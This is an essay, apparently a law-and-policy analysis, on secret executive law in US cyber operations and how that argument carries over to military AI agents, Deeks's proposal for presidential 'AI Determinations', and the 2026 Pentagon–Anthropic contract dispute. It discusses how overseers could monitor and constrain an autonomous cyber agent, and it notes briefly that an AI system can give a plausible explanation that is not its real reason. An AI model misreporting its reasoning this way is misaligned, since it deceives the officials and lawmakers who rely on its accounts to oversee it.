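Current law does not require presidents to publish directives like NSPM-13. According to Notice & Comment, a *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, the statute on publishing presidential orders has a broad exception for orders that bind only federal agencies and their employees. The Freedom of Information Act also exempts from disclosure material properly classified to protect national defense or foreign policy. *Secret Law* (*Georgetown Law Journal*, 2018) concludes that the executive branch has enormous discretion to keep law secret, that the courts have in effect endorsed the practice, and that Congress has done almost nothing about it.

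Rudesill returned to this problem in *Congress Must Heed Koh's Call to Surface Secret Law*, which Just Security published on January 7, 2025. Harold Koh, a Yale law professor and former State Department legal adviser, had called for reform of national security law. Rudesill addresses the secret law made by the executive branch and argues that Congress must make this law public.

In *Classified Legislation*, Rudesill sets out five rules for governing whatever secret law the country decides to keep, rather than proposing to abolish it. He thinks the addenda do well on the rule about announcement, because public statutes refer to them, but badly on the rule about expiry, because the statutes do not require end dates or declassification reviews.

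The August 2026 memorandum on cyber-enabled crime is a useful test case because it has a public text and a classified annex. It concerns action by vetted companies, not military commanders, against foreign criminal networks, so it has little bearing on delegation inside the Pentagon.

| Rule | What it requires | The August 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Public law is supreme | Secret law must not give the government more power than the public would expect from published law | Outsiders cannot tell without reading the annex |
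| No secret criminal law | Secret law must not create crimes or impose duties on the public | Outsiders cannot tell; the companies make this a hard case |
| Announcement | The government should announce new secret law and explain the legal basis for secret activities as fully as it safely can | Meets the first part, since the annex's existence is public |
| Expiry | Secret law should come with presumptive dates for lapsing and for declassification | Probably fails, unless the memorandum sets its own dates |
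| Review in several places | Each branch should have a review process, and Congress should have access to all secret law | Several departments must coordinate on operations, but outsiders cannot tell who reviews the annex itself |

The memorandum does better than NSPM-13 on announcement, but the workflow that would show how much control civilian officials have is secret. The memorandum probably has no expiry date, because presidential memoranda normally last until a president changes them. In a 2016 brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Rudesill gave four years as an example of a suitable term, which would make each new administration decide whether to keep the secret rules it inherited.

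The rule against secret criminal law is harder to apply because private companies are part of the public. A vetted company has chosen to take part and presumably learns the rules it must follow. Still, hacking is a federal crime, but the law exempts the lawfully authorized work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. If a company relied on that exemption and its protection depended on following the annex, a secret text would help determine whether its employees had committed a crime. It is unknown whether the annex has this effect.

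Congress may also have power over these companies. Rudesill suggests that the "land and naval Forces" could include the privateers of the founding era and "perhaps today's contractors". Privateers were privately owned ships that the government licensed to attack enemy shipping. A company licensed to attack criminal networks clearly resembles a privateer, although the networks are not an enemy state and Rudesill was writing eight years before the memorandum.

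### Would published rules help adversaries?

Publishing the rules on cyber operations could help the people the operations are meant to stop. If hackers knew that Cyber Command had to consult the State Department before entering a friendly country's networks, they would have another reason to rent servers there. If the rules stated how much damage would trigger a quick response, a hostile government could keep its attacks just below that level.

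Rudesill's distinction between law and fact answers part of this objection. His rules would still let the government hide its targets, its sources and the networks it has already entered. But a purely legal rule can also help an adversary, since a list of the officials who must agree to a response gives some idea of how long it will take.

But adversaries already know much of this law. The covert action statute and the surveillance act are public, and spy agencies have worked under them for decades. Congress publicly named the four countries against which Cyber Command may respond under section 1642. Anyone has been able to read PPD-20 since 2013, so it is the natural place to look for harm from disclosure. The main complaint about it was that review was slow, and secrecy would not have fixed that.

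The objection therefore justifies withholding some details, but not the whole procedure. Congress could publish which official must approve each broad class of operation and which departments that official must consult. It could keep exact damage thresholds and arrangements with particular countries in a classified annex that has an expiry date and that members of Congress could read.

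## Does the argument hold for AI in defense and intelligence?

Applying Rudesill's cyber argument to AI is an inference from his work, because none of the publications in his CV, which runs to spring 2025, is about AI. The closest entries are a panel on AI and national security that he chaired at Ohio State in 2018 and a session on industry, technology and modern war that he moderated at the Army War College in 2024. The Mershon Center's *Dakota Rudesill* page lists cyberlaw and secrecy among his areas of expertise, but not AI.

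Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, has made a related argument about AI. Her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) describes government secrecy as an outer black box and the AI system as a second one inside it, because even the system's designers often cannot say how it reached a result. Much of Deeks's worry is about systems that even officials with full access cannot understand, whereas Rudesill objects to law that citizens cannot read.

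Suppose Cyber Command gives the job of stopping the hospital attacks to an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of steps without asking a person to approve each one. The agent finds the rented server and shuts it down, and when the hackers move to another machine, it follows them.

### Public and classified rules

The part of the cyber argument about secret authority fits AI least well, because several of the main rules are public. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Congress required the defense secretary, in the defense authorization act for 2024, to tell the defense committees about changes to the directive, and in the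 act for 2025 it required yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

Public rules can still be weak. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, points out that the directive does not explain what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. It also leaves open who would be responsible for a system that broke the laws of war. The directive exempts cyber capabilities, so it would not cover the agent attacking the server. The authority for that attack would presumably still come from NSPM-13, the classified order on cyber operations, whether a person or a program carried it out.

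President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI has a public text and a classified annex. According to Patel, the memorandum requires agencies to make annual inventories of AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety, but does not require them to publish the inventories. Oversight staff must also report each year to the heads of their agencies and release unclassified versions of the reports as far as practicable. Patel described these requirements as current in July 2025, six months into the next administration, but they still depend on the president, as PPD-20 did.

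The Pentagon can also change its own AI guidelines unless Congress writes them into law. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use." In March Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would make two of the department's existing AI guidelines law, according to Townhall's *Lawmaker Introduces Measure to Restrict Military Artificial Intelligence Tech* (2026). Deeks writes that only the executive branch has imposed substantive rules on its own national security AI. Under the reporting duties, Congress learns what the department has approved, but the duties don't limit what the department may approve.

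So the AI rules are better known than the cyber rules, but hardly more secure. Much of what the government hides about military AI, such as which systems it uses, what they do and how often they fail, is fact rather than law in Rudesill's terms. His case for publication is weaker for such facts.

### Delegation, knowledge and speed

NSPM-13 passed decisions from one group of people to another, but an AI agent would make some decisions itself, such as which machine to enter next and in which country. Those choices follow from how engineers built and trained the system, so no president has to sign an order delegating them.

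In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the book, Deeks describes power shifting from lawyers and policymakers to engineers, who embed values in a system when they choose which outcomes it should favor. An engineer might train the agent to stop attacks quickly, regardless of whether the host country is an ally. The State Department could then lose its influence over these decisions without anyone overruling it. Deeks also expects many proposals for AI tools to come from junior officials and computer scientists, who may not see the foreign policy risks. This would weaken civilian control, though not through generals taking decisions from politicians, as in the usual account.

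Software could also make delegation stricter. Officials could block the agent from networks in any country they had not cleared in advance, which would resemble the preapproved responses that Jensen and Work proposed for Cyber Command. The block would be more reliable if engineers built it outside the model, since a model can behave in ways its developers did not intend.

Rudesill's worry about civilians' technical knowledge applies more easily to AI. Deeks cites the National Security Commission on AI, whose staff interviewed officials of varying seniority who "freely admit they do not understand basic AI concepts." The commission finished its work in 2021, before most officials had used a chatbot, so officials probably understand AI somewhat better now. In an older and more worrying episode, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how the National Security Agency's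 surveillance tools worked and therefore misdescribed them to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Those tools were much easier to explain than a modern AI model.

Hiring experts would help less with AI agents than with ordinary cyber tools. A good engineer can usually work out what a piece of attack code does by reading it, but the model behind an agent is a vast set of learned numbers, and researchers are still developing ways to interpret them. In a podcast interview, *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja 2025), Deeks welcomed that research but doubted it would remove the problem, partly because a system can give a plausible explanation that is not the real reason for its output. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor interviewing her, replied that people do this too. Deeks answered that Congress can at least keep questioning a cabinet secretary until it can tell whether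 the account is consistent. That is a fair distinction, but one of degree. Engineers can run the same model thousands of times on altered cases, which nobody can do with a secretary.

The speed of AI makes the cyber argument stronger. Deeks uses autonomous cyber tools as a case study because she thought they might be among the first autonomous AI systems in real use, and they show how quickly Congress could lose its role in decisions about force. She compares the danger to a flash crash, in which automated trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. If the hackers' server belonged to a government with its own defensive agent, the two systems could escalate before an official on either side understood what was happening. Deeks does not present this scenario as something that has occurred. But Gary Corn's objection that review of cyber operations takes too long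 would apply more strongly to an agent that acts in seconds. Officials would have to do nearly all their deliberating before they switched it on.

### Deeks's proposal for presidential approval

Deeks judges national security AI by what she calls public law values, which require officials to obey the law, act competently, give reasons for their decisions and answer for their mistakes. She chose procedural values because people who disagree about whether the government should build a certain facial recognition tool may still agree on how it should decide.

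Secrecy already makes each of these values harder to uphold, and Deeks argues that AI adds to the difficulty. A government lawyer may be unable to find out whether a contractor trained a model on data that the government needed a warrant to collect. Lawmakers also seem to have assumed in some laws that a human would make a particular judgment, which leaves the lawyer unsure whether a machine may make it. Outsiders who want to hold someone accountable for a drone strike often cannot tell whether the CIA or the Pentagon carried it out. If an AI system had picked the wrong target, they would also have to work out whether the fault lay with the developer, the people who supplied the data or the officer who relied on the result.

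Her main remedy is a statute modeled on covert action law. Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, set out an early version. It would cover AI tools that pose a significant risk of loss of life, and tools whose unauthorized disclosure could foreseeably do serious damage to US diplomatic or military relations. Her examples include systems that could start an armed conflict on their own, and systems that lead directly to decisions to detain people. Before an agency used such a tool, the president would sign an "AI Determination" that

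- briefly describes the tool and names the agencies that may use it;
- determines that its use is necessary to promote national security;
- assesses that its use would not violate the Constitution or US law;
- concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The president would have to notify certain committees of Congress soon afterward and keep them informed, including about significant failures and changes in how agencies used the tool. Deeks expects that, because the president would have to sign, the White House would set up a group of lawyers from several agencies to review drafts, as administrations have done for covert action. If presidential approval proved too slow, cabinet officials could sign instead.

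By Patel's account, the book also proposes a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, a notification rule like the one in the War Powers Resolution, and a joint congressional committee on AI. In a March 2026 lecture described by Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks still recommended presidential approval and suggested that foreign allies could press the United States to respect the same values.

Deeks's proposal, like Rudesill's for nuclear weapons, would be a process statute. But it would have the president approve a tool, while Rudesill's cyber chapter is about review of operations. The agent might well need a presidential determination, because its exposure could anger the friendly country hosting the server. Once the president had signed, however, Cyber Command could presumably use the agent repeatedly under its existing authority, so a single signature might cover hundreds of attacks.

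Patel, who co-directs the Brennan Center's national security program, thinks reporting to Congress would improve on current practice but doubts that the covert action model fits. Covert action law is designed for separate actions that a president can approve and describe. An AI system that supports battlefield command may run all day, so Congress would have to define which AI-assisted decisions or incidents must be reported. Patel also asks whether legislators would need training data, case studies or simulations to judge a system, and whether they and their staff could understand them.

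Congress could answer part of this objection by requiring a new determination whenever an agency gave a system a new task, connected it to weapons or replaced the underlying model. Congress's lack of interest would be harder to overcome. Deeks herself notes that both parties see AI as key to competing with China, which gives legislators little reason to slow it down. In 2018, Congress also loosened the rules for cyber operations by exempting clandestine military ones from the requirement for a presidential finding.

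Publishing the statute would let the public see who must approve a high-risk system and by what standard. The determinations would probably stay classified, as covert action findings do. They might be secret law by Rudesill's definition, since they would state which agencies may use a tool. Patel suggests that agencies could publish unclassified summaries of their AI inventories and that Congress could require declassification reviews of important surveillance court opinions on AI. The government has already released many of that court's opinions in redacted form, which suggests that it can disclose more than it usually admits.

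None of this would show why the agent entered one machine and not another. Overseers would also need records of what the model did, test results and error rates. Patel proposes that Congress require the government to give the surveillance court error rates and information on training data when it applies for surveillance that uses AI. An error rate does not explain a decision, but a judge or a senator can use it to decide how far to trust the system. Rudesill's remedy of publishing the rules therefore addresses only part of the problem with AI, and some of the rest requires testing.

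### When a private company supplies the model

Contractors work on cyber operations too, but a handful of companies own the strongest AI models and know far more about them than their government customers do. This raises the question of whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its product, a question Rudesill did not have to answer in the chapter. In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, brought this question to court.

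According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had asked the company in the fall of 2025 to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses," and Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

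On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He told its representatives that if it didn't, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

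The government appealed to civilian control. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander in chief and the leaders he appoints, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. This argument has considerable merit, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a commander should not learn in the middle of an operation that a supplier objects to it.

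Anthropic replied that it accepted this principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions," and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the two limits mainly as judgments about the product. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

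The word "veto" overstates what Anthropic could do. The court found that the limits were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If an agency had broken the terms in a classified program, the company might never have known.

Rudesill's work bears most directly on the dispute through the phrase "any lawful use," which is only as restrictive as the law, and some of that law is secret. Before the 2013 leak, a company that agreed to any lawful use could not have known that the surveillance court considered bulk collection of phone records lawful. Secret law could leave a supplier today equally unsure of what it is agreeing to. This doesn't show that the supplier should decide for itself which uses to allow. Contract terms are a poor substitute for public law because, as Deeks notes, the public generally doesn't know what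 government contracts contain.

The courts have so far disagreed about the government's response. On August 27 the California court held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government owed the company due process before imposing them. It also found that the designation violated the procurement statute Hegseth had used. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models through a back door, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. The court added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

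On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government on a parallel exclusion under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority found "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a national security risk covered by the statute, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court reasoned that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job.

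At oral argument, Judge Neomi Rao called Anthropic's model "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas said it was still unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both later voted for the government. Deeks had warned that opaque systems would make it harder for courts to check the executive. Here the opacity seems to have given the judges a reason to defer to the executive. But that reason applies equally to the models of Anthropic's competitors, which the Pentagon was willing to buy.

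Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still pending in November.

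Patel predicted in 2025 that AI companies were unlikely to restrain national security agencies because they were pushing so hard to sell to them. Anthropic's refusal is an exception, but what followed mostly supports the prediction. Hegseth said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and any company watching the case has seen what can happen to a company that refuses.

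The cases concern how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, so neither court had to decide who should set the limits on military AI. Congress could address that question through its power to make rules for the armed forces, by passing a bill like Slotkin's or a statute like the one Deeks proposes. Such a law, unlike Anthropic's contract, would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used.
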